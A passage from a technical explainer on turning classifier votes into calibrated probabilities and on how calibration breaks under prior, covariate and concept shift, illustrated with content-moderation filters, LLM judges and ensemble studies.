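With these costs, the cost-optimal threshold is t/(t + 1 − t) = t, so the best classifier at each t outputs yes exactly when the true probability of harm, q, is above t. At t = 0.05, missing a harmful post counts 19 times as much as flagging a harmless one, so the classifier should flag any post with more than a 5% chance of harm. If every member's output is correct for its threshold, a post with q = 0.70 gets a yes at 70% of the thresholds.

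To apply the error penalties in training, a developer can weight harmful posts by 1 − t and harmless posts by t. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so reweighting one class is enough.

Related methods also get probabilities from classifiers that output only yes or no. Halck's earlier *Using Hard Classifiers to Estimate Conditional Class Probabilities* changes some training labels at random and leaves the learning algorithm alone. For example, randomly relabelling a third of the harmless posts as harmful turns a true probability of 0.25 into 0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.50. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels then has its boundary where the original probability was 0.25. Halck reports encouraging results on a toy problem and on one with real data. *A Note on Posterior Probability Estimation for Classifiers* (2019) instead repeatedly rebuilds a classifier with different ratios of negative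 to positive cases.

Probing can separate posts that have the same score but different probabilities, which thresholds on that score cannot do. In the earlier gaming-forum example, the true probabilities for low-scoring posts were 0 on the forum and 0.40 elsewhere, and those for high-scoring posts were 0.60 and 1.00. Recalibrating the score gives only 0.20 for low-scoring posts and 0.80 for high-scoring ones. Ten ideal probing members would give the four groups zero, four, six and ten votes, removing the whole grouping loss of 0.04. A member trained at t = 0.25, for example, lowers its expected cost by learning to distinguish low-scoring forum posts from low-scoring posts elsewhere. This works only if the members' inputs include where a post comes from and the learning algorithm uses that information.

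### How far off can the vote share be?

Langford and Zadrozny proved a bound on the error, which Tasche restates in a slightly simpler form. Let v be the vote share over all values of t between 0 and 1. Then

E[(v − q)²] ≤ 2 ∫₀¹ (cost of the member at t − lowest possible cost at t) dt

The left side is the mean squared error against the true probability, so it includes both calibration loss and grouping loss. The right side is twice the members' average excess cost.

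The bound follows from comparing the expected losses of the two answers. For a single post with true probability q, saying yes at threshold t has expected loss (1 − q)t and saying no has expected loss q(1 − t), a difference of t − q. A wrong yes at a threshold above q therefore adds an excess loss of t − q, and a wrong no at a threshold below q adds q − t. To move the vote share a distance d away from q, the wrong answers must cover a stretch of thresholds at least d long. Their total excess loss is smallest when that stretch is right next to q, where it equals ∫₀ᵈ u du = d²/2. So d² is at most twice the excess loss, and averaging over posts gives the bound.

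Suppose q is 0.70 and the members with thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 wrongly vote yes. The vote share is 0.80, the squared error is 0.01, and twice the excess cost is also 0.01. If the members between 0.90 and 1.00 wrongly vote yes instead, the squared error is the same but twice the excess cost is 0.05, so the bound is loose. If the members between 0.60 and 0.70 wrongly vote no while those between 0.70 and 0.80 wrongly vote yes, the errors cancel and the vote share is exactly right.

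In that last case the answers are out of order, since the post passes some thresholds and fails lower ones. Langford and Zadrozny's original method sorts the answers before reading off a probability. Tasche points out that averaging the answers has the same effect. He also shows that, averaged over all values of t, the loss from applying the threshold t to the vote share is no higher than the loss from using the member trained for t.

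The bound requires only a low average excess cost, so a few poor members do little harm. It also compares each member with the best possible classifier instead of a perfect one, so it stays useful when many posts are ambiguous. But it guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.10 only if the average excess cost is 0.005 or less. In the gaming-forum example, even the best possible classifiers have an average cost of 0.06, so the members' average cost may exceed the minimum by only about 8%. The developer can measure the members' costs on labelled posts but doesn't know the minimum, so the bound is more useful for explaining why probing works than for certifying a particular ensemble.

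### Costs at every threshold and the Brier score

The factor of 2 comes from an identity that links these costs to the Brier score. If a filter gives a harmful post the probability p, every threshold above p misses it. Summing the costs over those thresholds gives ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2. For a harmless post, every threshold below p produces a false positive, at a total cost of ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2. Both results are half of (p − Y)², and so

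Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ (cost when the threshold is t) dt

A harmless post scored 0.90, for instance, incurs a loss of 0.405 over all thresholds, which is half of the 0.81 it contributes to the Brier score. So a learner that can minimise the Brier score directly already does what probing does with many classifiers. The project page *Machine Learning Reductions* describes probing as a way to do regression with squared loss using only a classifier.

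The identity also suggests a different way to combine two filters that output probabilities. Suppose filter A has the lower loss at every threshold up to 0.50 and filter B at every threshold above it. Tasche's construction uses A's decisions at the low thresholds and B's at the high ones. With ten votes, the five for thresholds 0.05 to 0.45 come from A and the five for 0.55 to 0.95 come from B. A post that A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.80 gets five yes votes from A and three from B, so its combined probability is 0.80. The combination's Brier score is never higher than that of the better filter, which a linear pool does not guarantee. However, the crossing point has to be estimated from labelled data, and a small sample can put it in the wrong place.

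All this assumes that a user whose costs call for a threshold of t applies t to the score as it stands. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show how much depends on that assumption. They compare two models, averaging the loss over all cost ratios:

| How the threshold is set | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to t | 0.328 | 0.231 |
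| So that a fraction t of cases lies below it | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks cases better than model B, but its scores are poor probabilities, so it performs worse than B under the first two rules and better under the third. The third rule sets F to the distribution of the model's own scores, which makes the vote share a percentile rank. Percentile ranks happened to work better than raw scores for model A, but they are not calibrated in general and would be far too high on a platform where 5% of posts are harmful.

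When harm is rare, most posts get no votes from ten evenly spaced thresholds, and the ensemble cannot distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.04. The developer can put more thresholds near zero, but then the votes need unequal weights. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), which uses probing to estimate the base rate of a new population, weights each vote by the gap between its threshold and the next one down. With thresholds at 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, a post with a true probability of 0.07 passes three and gets 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.05. This method rounds the probability down to the highest threshold the post has passed.

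### Noisy and correlated members

Real members make errors of their own. Suppose each member's score is the true probability plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.20. With many members and independent errors, the expected vote shares are:

| True probability | All thresholds at 0.50, no errors | All thresholds at 0.50, with errors | Evenly spread thresholds, with errors |
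|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

An error in the score has the same effect as an opposite error in the threshold, so noise in the scores effectively spreads out thresholds that were set equal. This is why a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that each cast a vote, produces intermediate vote shares without anyone varying the thresholds. But the size of this spread depends on how erratic the trees are, which need not be related to how often posts are harmful. The equal-threshold ensemble is overconfident with errors of 0.20, but with errors of 0.50 it would give the post at 0.95 a vote share of only 0.82, which is too low.

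Evenly spread thresholds do much better in the middle of the scale. Near the ends, the errors pull the vote share towards the middle, as they do with averaged forecasts.

Chance also matters when an ensemble has few members. *Estimating the Operating Characteristics of Ensemble Methods* (Gamst, Reyes and Walker, 2017) treats the members as random draws from all the classifiers that a training procedure could have produced. If 70% of those classifiers would vote yes on a post, the number of yes votes among K members follows a binomial distribution, and the vote share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/K), which is 0.14 for ten members and 0.05 for a hundred. Larger ensembles can also differ noticeably. Gamst and colleagues built two random forests of 256 trees from the same 10,000 images and tested them on the same 10,000 others. The forests' curves of true positives against false positives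 were visibly different, only because of random choices made while growing the trees.

Spreading the thresholds reduces this noise because the votes of the most lenient and strictest members are rarely in doubt. For the post at 0.70 in the last column of the table, the standard deviation is about 0.10 with ten members.

Adding members does not reduce the errors they share. If all the filters were trained on the same posts, they may all misclassify the same slang. If the error still has a standard deviation of 0.20, but half of its variance is common to all members, even an unlimited ensemble would estimate the true probability with an error whose standard deviation is about 0.14. Shared errors also make the ensemble overconfident, because the posts with the highest vote shares include a disproportionate number that all the members scored too high.

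The vote share is another uncalibrated score, so the practical solution is to recalibrate it on labelled posts. With ten equally weighted votes, this means estimating at most eleven frequencies, one for each possible number of yes votes. Spreading out the thresholds still helps, because it distributes the posts over more of those eleven values. If nearly all posts get either no yes votes or ten, recalibration can correct the probabilities for those two groups but cannot distinguish between posts within each group.

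### Strict and lenient language-model judges

This approach is worth trying with language-model judges, which are language models prompted to assess text. A judge often returns only a verdict. Users can't set its threshold directly, but they can make it stricter or more lenient by rewording the prompt. For example, a platform could ask one judge to flag a post if there is any chance it breaks the rules, and another to flag it only if the violation is beyond doubt.

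In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured how much the design of an LLM judge changes its verdicts. They combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 designs. Each design was shown the verified answers and judged the same 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%.

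The direction of the errors varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, meaning wrong answers accepted as correct. Leniency was 81.3% with minimal prompts and 52.4% with the most detailed ones, and detailed prompts made nine of the ten models stricter. The choice of model mattered even more. On answers where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, some models made only false positives and others only false negatives. Reasoning effort had almost no effect.

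These percentages describe few verdicts, since a judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600. A leniency of 81.3% means about 17 of those errors are false positives, and 52.4% means about 11. All 60 designs agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so changing the design could only affect the other 171. Leniency describes which way the errors fall, whereas a threshold is the probability at which a judge switches from no to yes. A detailed prompt may also change what the judge understands by "correct" as well as how cautious it is.

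The accuracy figure also needs some caution, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the label counted as correct was the verdict that at least 90% of the designs agreed on. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as a success. Comparing an answer with a verified solution is also easier than judging a post, which has no such solution.

The same study's ratings of toxic sentences are closer to content moderation. The judges gave a number instead of a verdict, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Judges asked to use a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than people did, and changing the scale alone could shift a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. If a platform flags every sentence rated above a fixed number, changing the scale unintentionally moves the effective threshold.

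Vaugrante and Hagendorff treat differences in strictness as a source of inconsistency and recommend averaging or majority voting across two or three models. They did not turn the verdicts into probabilities or test whether deliberately varying strictness would calibrate a panel. Their results do show that prompts can change strictness with little loss of accuracy, which the method requires.

A platform that wanted to try it would need labelled posts, because the threshold implied by a prompt is unknown. Suppose a lenient, a medium and a strict prompt judge 1,000 labelled posts, and every post flagged by a stricter prompt is also flagged by the more lenient ones. The result might be:

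| Yes votes | Vote share | Posts | Harmful posts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 80 | 16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |

The raw vote shares are too high for every post with at least one vote, but the last column gives a usable probability for each vote count. At the earlier threshold of 0.25, the platform should flag posts with two or more votes. Three equally strict prompts would put nearly all posts in the top and bottom rows, so the platform could not separate posts at 0.20 from those at 0.50.

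### Other uses of several thresholds

Two recent methods also give an ensemble several thresholds, but neither aims at a probability. Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, combine small classifiers that detect attempts to make a language model misbehave. They trained each of nine members on a different collection of prompts, so a score of 0.60 may mean something different from each. For every member they find the threshold τ with the best F1 score, a measure that balances catching malicious prompts against flagging harmless ones, and then shift the member's scores so that τ lands on 0.50:

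shifted score = score − τ + 0.50

The ensemble averages the shifted scores of a few randomly chosen members and compares the result with 0.50. Suppose one member has τ = 0.30 and scores a prompt 0.35, while another has τ = 0.80 and scores it 0.70. The raw scores average 0.525, so the ensemble would flag the prompt if it used them. The shifted scores are 0.55 and 0.40, which average 0.475, so the prompt passes.

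Shifting the members' scores to line them up on a single cut is the reverse of spreading the thresholds. It makes sense for a yes-or-no decision, but the result is not a probability, since a score of 0.95 from the first member becomes 1.15. The shift matches the members' scales at only one point, and that point may represent a different probability for each member because the threshold with the best F1 depends on the share of malicious prompts in the member's own data. On collections not used for training or setting thresholds, the ensemble missed 34% of malicious prompts and flagged 31% of harmless ones.

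The other method looks for one threshold and uses an ensemble to estimate it more reliably. In *Ensemble Threshold Calibration for Stable Sensitivity Control*, Daras (2025) matches shapes between digital maps, aiming to find a set fraction of the true matches, such as 90%. Four statistical rules each estimate the threshold on 200 resamples of the calibration data. The method averages the four estimates with weights inversely proportional to their variances, so an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts four times as much as one with 0.02. It repeats this on nine subsamples and keeps the lowest of the nine thresholds, which accepts the most matches.

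On one dataset with a target of 70%, this method found 70.1% of the matches, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between runs. A standard rule applied to a random sample found 71.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.2 points. There was less to gain on a larger dataset, where every method was already stable to within 0.7 points. Daras treats the differences between thresholds as estimation error to be averaged out. Probing needs those differences, because without them the ensemble would give ten identical votes.

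## What happens to probabilities and thresholds when the data change?

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) cites experiments in which standard recalibration methods failed under distribution shift. *LLM-as-classifier* (You, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) predicts that even an accurate text classifier will degrade once live data drift. How the classifier degrades, and what would repair it, depends on what has changed in the data.

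### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the content of a post and Y its label. Their joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the kinds of shift by which of four distributions change: the base rate, P(Y); what harmful and harmless posts look like, P(X | Y); the mix of posts, P(X); and the true probability of harm for each post, P(Y | X).

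| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior shift | What each class looks like | The base rate | A ban on anonymous accounts cuts every kind of harmful post by the same proportion |
| Covariate shift | The true probability for each post | The mix of posts | A new livestream feature brings in a flood of chat messages |
| Concept shift | In the purest case, the mix of posts | Both what each class looks like and the true probability for a given post | The platform stops treating insults against politicians as harmful |

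Covariate shift can change the base rate, as prior shift does. If chat messages are abusive more often than other posts, adding them raises the base rate, but this is still covariate shift as long as the true probability that a given message is abusive stays the same. Prior shift changes the true probability for ambiguous posts. For example, a violent joke is less likely to be a real threat on a platform with few threats. Prior shift differs from concept shift in that real threats look the same as before.

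Under these definitions, prior and covariate shift can coincide only if a post's content always determines its label, because only label probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same when the base rate changes. Covariate and concept shift exclude each other. But real changes often mix these types of shift. An election, for example, might bring more abuse, more political posts and a new rule about candidates. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) discusses a broader category, factorizable joint shift, which includes both prior and covariate shift. Under factorizable joint shift, the frequency of each combination of content and label is multiplied by two factors, one that depends only on the content and one that depends only on the label.

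### Correcting for a new base rate

Prior shift has an exact correction. By Bayes' rule, a post with content x and a base rate of π has

odds of harm = P(x | Y = 1)/P(x | Y = 0) × π/(1 − π)

The first factor depends only on what the two classes look like, so a prior shift leaves it alone. If the base rate moves from π to π′, then

new odds = k × old odds, where k = [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, credits the general formula to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues and notes that a version for logistic regression was in use by 1979.

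Suppose the base rate of harmful posts falls from 10% to 1%. The ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old is k = (1/99)/(1/9) = 1/11. A calibrated score of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 4/11, or a probability of about 0.27. Counting posts gives the same answer. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts in the calibration data score 0.80, of which 400 are harmful and 100 harmless. After the shift, 10,000 posts include a tenth as many harmful posts and 1.1 times as many harmless ones, so 40 harmful and 110 harmless posts score 0.80, and 40/150 is about 0.27.

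The count also shows that the score only has to be calibrated on the old data, not equal to the true probability of each post, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

A cost-optimal threshold t applies to the new probability. If the shift multiplies the odds at every score by k, the equivalent threshold on the old scale is the score whose odds are t/(1 − t) divided by k. With k = 1/11, a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.92 and a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.79. A platform that leaves the threshold at 0.50 will flag posts with only a 1 in 12 chance of being harmful.

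The platform has to estimate the new base rate, and the estimate may be rough. If the rate is between 0.5% and 2%, a threshold of 0.50 corresponds to between 0.84 and 0.96 on the old scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier can support good decisions in this situation if it is calibrated within that band, even if miscalibrated elsewhere.

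Calibration matters a great deal inside the band. If a filter gives 0.90 to posts of which 80% are harmful, the formula turns 0.90 into 0.45, although the correct probability is 0.27. Overconfident classifiers therefore need recalibration, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. The correction adds ln k, here −2.40, to the log-odds of every post, which is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = ln k. Temperature scaling cannot replace it because b is always 0.

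Sometimes developers cause the prior shift themselves. Flores and colleagues note that many medical scores come from training data with more balanced classes than those found in clinics. With equal classes in training and 5% harmful posts in use, k is 1/19, so a score of 0.50 corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.05. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) uses a shift from equal classes to 80% positives to illustrate that even the best possible classifier needs this correction. If the developer balanced the data by sampling at random within each class, the formula's assumption holds by construction. González and colleagues caution that the assumption is difficult to verify in other cases.

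### Moving every member's threshold

An ensemble with varied thresholds doesn't adapt to a new base rate by itself. Each member still flags the same fraction of harmful posts and the same fraction of harmless ones, and a given post gets the same votes as before, even though the probability that it is harmful has changed.

If ten ensemble members apply the thresholds 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 to a calibrated score and the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, each threshold t has to move to 11t/(1 + 10t). The new thresholds are about 0.37, 0.66, 0.79, 0.86, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.995.

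| Score | True frequency after the shift | Vote share, old thresholds | Vote share, moved thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.96 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With probing, each member is a separately trained classifier, and the developer makes the same adjustment by multiplying the training weight of harmful posts by k and retraining.

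A platform can also leave the votes alone and correct the frequency attached to each vote count. This suits language-model judges, whose prompts have no threshold to adjust. In the earlier example of three prompts, 10.8% of posts were harmful, and the frequencies were 0.90 for three votes and 0.50 for two. At a base rate of 1% these become 0.43 and 0.08, so a platform with a threshold of 0.25 should now flag only posts that get all three votes. This method loses detail at the top of the scale, because posts at 0.96 and 0.99 both get ten votes with the old thresholds.

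When an ensemble combines probabilities, the correction should be applied once, to the combined result. The two independent filters that each gave a post 0.20 at a base rate of 5% had a combined probability of 0.54. If the base rate falls to 1%, the correct combined probability is 0.19. Correcting each filter first and then combining them with the old base rate applies k twice and gives 0.04.

### A change of mix

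Covariate shift doesn't change any post's true probability. Tasche calls it benign in principle, because a classifier that outputs true probabilities needs no adjustment. But *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that it can still hurt any classifier that falls short of this ideal, and in practice every classifier does.

Suppose a filter gives 0.70 to certain news comments and to certain chat messages. Of the news comments with this score, 90% are harmful, and of the chat messages, 50%. If the two types are equally common, 70% of the posts at this score are harmful and the filter is calibrated there. Then livestreaming takes off, and the mix becomes 10% news comments and 90% chat. The share of harmful posts is now

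0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.54

The filter is now overconfident at 0.70, although each comment and message is exactly as likely to be harmful as before. If news comments had grown to 90% instead, the harmful share at that score would be 0.86 and the filter would be underconfident.

The cause is grouping loss. In both mixes, every post's true probability lies 0.20 from its score, which gives a squared error of 0.04. In the old mix the errors cancel on average, so all of the 0.04 is grouping loss and a reliability diagram looks perfect. In the new mix they no longer cancel, which leaves a gap of 0.16 between 0.70 and 0.54. Squaring that gap gives a calibration loss of 0.026, and the remaining 0.014 is grouping loss.

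Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that grouping loss is larger on unfamiliar data. They took 15 image networks trained on ordinary photographs and tested them on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. Most networks had substantial grouping loss, and isotonic regression did not reduce it. One recalibrated network was right on average but strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. On ordinary photographs, the networks showed little or no detectable grouping loss. A text model trained on five topics showed the same contrast between those topics and five new ones. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the method gives only a lower bound, so it could have missed some grouping loss on the familiar data. Still, the result suggests that a filter recalibrated on new data may become badly miscalibrated when the mix of data changes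 again.

Unlabelled posts do not show whether the base rate or the mix of posts has changed. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift under the paper's assumptions. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 old posts look hostile, half of those 200 are harmful, and none of the other 800 are. Later, 300 of 1,000 posts look hostile. Under covariate shift, half of those 300 are harmful. Under prior shift, the increase comes from a rise in the base rate from 10% to about 21%, and about 71% of the 300 are harmful. Telling the two apart requires labels or knowledge of what happened on the platform.

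### Calibration within many groups

A filter that gave the news comments 0.90 and the chat messages 0.50 would stay calibrated in any mix of the two. Multicalibration generalises this idea by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where groups may overlap. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

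E[h(X)(Y − p) | p] = 0

for every score p and every function h in the collection. For an ordinary group, h is 1 for posts in the group and 0 for all others, but h can also be any set of weights.

The density ratio w(x) measures how much more common posts like x are in the new mix than in the old. Under covariate shift, averages over new posts equal w-weighted averages over old ones. So if w is among the functions h, the average error at each score is also zero in the new mix. In the example, w is 0.2 for news comments and 1.8 for chat. The weighted error of the original filter at 0.70 is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.20 = −0.16, which is the gap that appeared. Wu and colleagues attribute the general result to Kim and colleagues.

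The platform does not need to know the new mix in advance, as long as its collection of groups covers that mix. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that covering a family of possible reweightings gives estimates comparable to those from the best reweighting in that family, without any data from the new population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites experiments in which predictors built this way matched and often beat standard reweighting.

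Listing the groups by hand takes a lot of work, and groups with few posts make overfitting more likely. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does not need the list, which Meta uses on hundreds of models. It trains decision trees on the post's features and the filter's current score to find and correct the regions where the score is wrong. Each correction changes which posts share a score, so the method repeats this until the log-loss on held-out data stops improving. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. Across more than 120 models on another platform, it improved ECE for 86% and log-loss for 89%. These results show that multicalibration is practical at scale, but they do not separately measure how it performs after a shift.

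Multicalibration protects only against changes that the groups describe. A filter multicalibrated by language and post format can still fail if the age mix of the users changes. Multicalibration also doesn't protect against prior shift. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, the improved filter's scores of 0.90 and 0.50 should be 0.45 and 0.08.

Wu and colleagues extend the condition to functions of the label as well as the content, which can cover some concept shifts. A filter that satisfies it for a set of populations relies on signals that mean the same thing in all of them, and recalibrating the filter for any one population could barely improve it. However, if the collection of functions is very broad, there may be no useful filter that satisfies the condition. For example, if the label itself is one of the functions, the filter would have to predict every label perfectly. The developer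 also has to include the relevant changes in advance, which is impossible when they come from a policy that nobody has written yet.

### Changed policies and new slang

Suppose the calibration data contain 200 posts with a phrase about picnics, and 4 of them are harmful. Then users adopt the phrase as code for arranging fights, a meaning absent from the old data, and 60% of new posts with it are harmful. Giving more weight to the old picnic posts does not help, because 2% of them are harmful at any weight. Giving more weight to all harmful posts, as in the prior-shift formula, would require a factor of about 74 to raise the predicted probability for posts with the phrase from 0.02 to 0.60. The same factor would raise an unrelated post's probability from 0.20 to 0.95.

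A change of policy can have the same effect without any change in the posts. González and colleagues use Amazon reviews with one to five stars, where the definition of a positive review is a choice. Among the book reviews, 74% have four or five stars and 58% have five. If a shop first counts both ratings as positive and later counts only five stars, the base rate falls by 16 percentage points, but the text of the reviews stays the same. The prior-shift formula would lower the odds of all reviews by the same factor, even though five-star reviews are still positive and only the labels of four-star reviews have changed.

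González and colleagues conclude that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind, so the classifier has to learn from new labels. Covariate shift may also require new labels if the new posts are unlike any in the old data, because there are then no relevant old examples to reweight.

### Losing calibration without losing the ranking

The number of labels needed to repair the filter depends on whether it still ranks posts correctly. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so prior shift does not change it, as Tasche shows. In the earlier example, posts scored 0.80 came to have a 0.27 probability of being harmful, but the filter still distinguished harmful from harmless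 posts as well as before. A shift that changes the AUC therefore cannot be a pure prior shift.

Covariate shift can change both calibration and AUC. If a filter ranks news comments well and chat messages poorly, its overall ranking will tend to get worse as the share of chat messages grows, even though it ranks each type as well as before.

Some concept shifts leave the filter's ranking usable. If a new policy counts only more severe posts as harmful, the most severe posts may still score highest, and the platform needs only enough new labels to fit a new recalibration map or find a new threshold. But posts that use the picnic phrase as a new code score near 0.02, below many harmless posts. No non-decreasing map can lift them above posts with higher scores, so the platform has to change the filter itself.

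### Unfamiliar posts and shared failures

A neural network can be confident about a post unlike anything in its training data because its score measures the evidence for one class against the other. It has no separate output for unfamiliarity unless the developer adds one. For example, suppose a small filter's logit is 2n − 3, where n is the number of hostile words in a post, and the training posts contain between zero and three such words. Their scores are 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, which may be well calibrated. Song lyrics with ten hostile words have a logit of 17 and a score above 0.9999999, because the logit keeps rising linearly beyond the range of the training data. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only lowers the score to 0.9998.

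The filter can just as easily make the opposite error and give a threat written entirely in new slang a score of 0.05, a confident "harmless", because the threat contains no hostile words that the filter recognises. Large networks compute far more complicated functions, but they too extend patterns from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. González and colleagues describe the same weakness in classifiers generally. If some kinds of input were rare in training and later become common, the learned probabilities for them can be wrong even when the true relation between content and label has not changed.

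Adding members to an ensemble does not help it catch threats written in new slang if all the members learned from the same posts and none of those posts contained the slang. If three filters each miss 10% of threats and their errors are independent, all three miss only 1 threat in 1,000. But all three miss 1 in 10 if they miss the same threats because none of them has seen the slang.

Disagreement between members is not a reliable warning in such cases. Suppose ten members learned slopes between 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 2. Their logits for the song lyrics range from 12 to 22, so every score is above 0.99999. Averaging these scores does not reduce the overconfidence because they are nearly identical. Spreading the thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 also makes no difference, because the lyrics' scores exceed all of them.

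Members with different inputs are less likely to fail together. A filter that uses an account's history may catch a threat that every text filter misses because of its slang. But that filter also learned from labels that followed the old policy, so a policy change can make all the members wrong at once, however different their inputs.

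## How well do ensembles stay calibrated when the data change?

Ensembles usually stay better calibrated than their members when the data change, but they still tend to become overconfident. In an influential early comparison, *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained networks on ordinary images, text and records of ad clicks, then tested them on altered data. The alterations to photographs included blur, noise and fog at five levels of intensity. They compared a single network, the same network after temperature scaling, ensembles of several copies of it, and several approximations to Bayesian inference.

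Every method became less accurate and less calibrated as the images became more corrupted. Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on unaltered images like those in the calibration data, but left it overconfident on heavily corrupted ones. The ensembles declined the least overall.

That ranking is relative. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, tested ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on copies with 15 types of corruption. On clean images the ensemble was right 96.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.8%. On corrupted images its accuracy fell to 76.8% and its ECE rose to 9.8%. (These ECEs compare accuracy with confidence.)

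### Ensembles and larger single networks

An ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much computation as one member, so a larger single network is a fairer comparison. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, using 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested single networks and ensembles on the original kind of image and on new ones, including images from a different source in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

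The ensembles were no better calibrated on the new images than single networks that had similar calibration on the original ones. Mixing different network designs in one ensemble did not change this. In one matched pair, an ensemble of four small networks had about the same Brier score as a single wider network, both on the original test images (about 0.084) and on a newly collected set (about 0.210).

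For this comparison, Abe and colleagues had to replace ECE with a measure based on squared calibration errors, because a network's ECE on the original images was a poor predictor of its ECE on the new ones. A platform therefore can't rely on the lowest current ECE to identify the filter that will stay calibrated after a shift.

They also tested a popular explanation for the success of ensembles, which is that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs and so make the average more cautious. The test uses an identity:

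uncertainty of the average = mean uncertainty of the members + disagreement

Here the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, and disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For example, if two binary filters give a post probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 for the same class, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. Their average probability of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the disagreement.

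The ensemble members disagreed more on the new images, but they were also individually more uncertain. At the same level of uncertainty, they disagreed about as much on the new data as on the original data. Disagreement therefore adds little warning beyond what the members' own scores give.

Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve on a given network, since training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy. Their results concern neural networks and may not apply to random forests.

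### Training methods that soften labels

An ensemble's calibration also depends on how confident its members are before averaging. Some training methods deliberately reduce confidence. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. Both can help a single overconfident network, but averaging several networks trained this way lowers confidence again.

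Wen and colleagues found that this made ensembles badly underconfident on clean images. For ensembles of four networks, the ECEs were:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mixup for some classes only | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
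| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup lowered the ensemble's confidence. This made calibration much worse on clean images, where the ensemble was right 97% of the time, but better on corrupted images, where it would otherwise have been overconfident.

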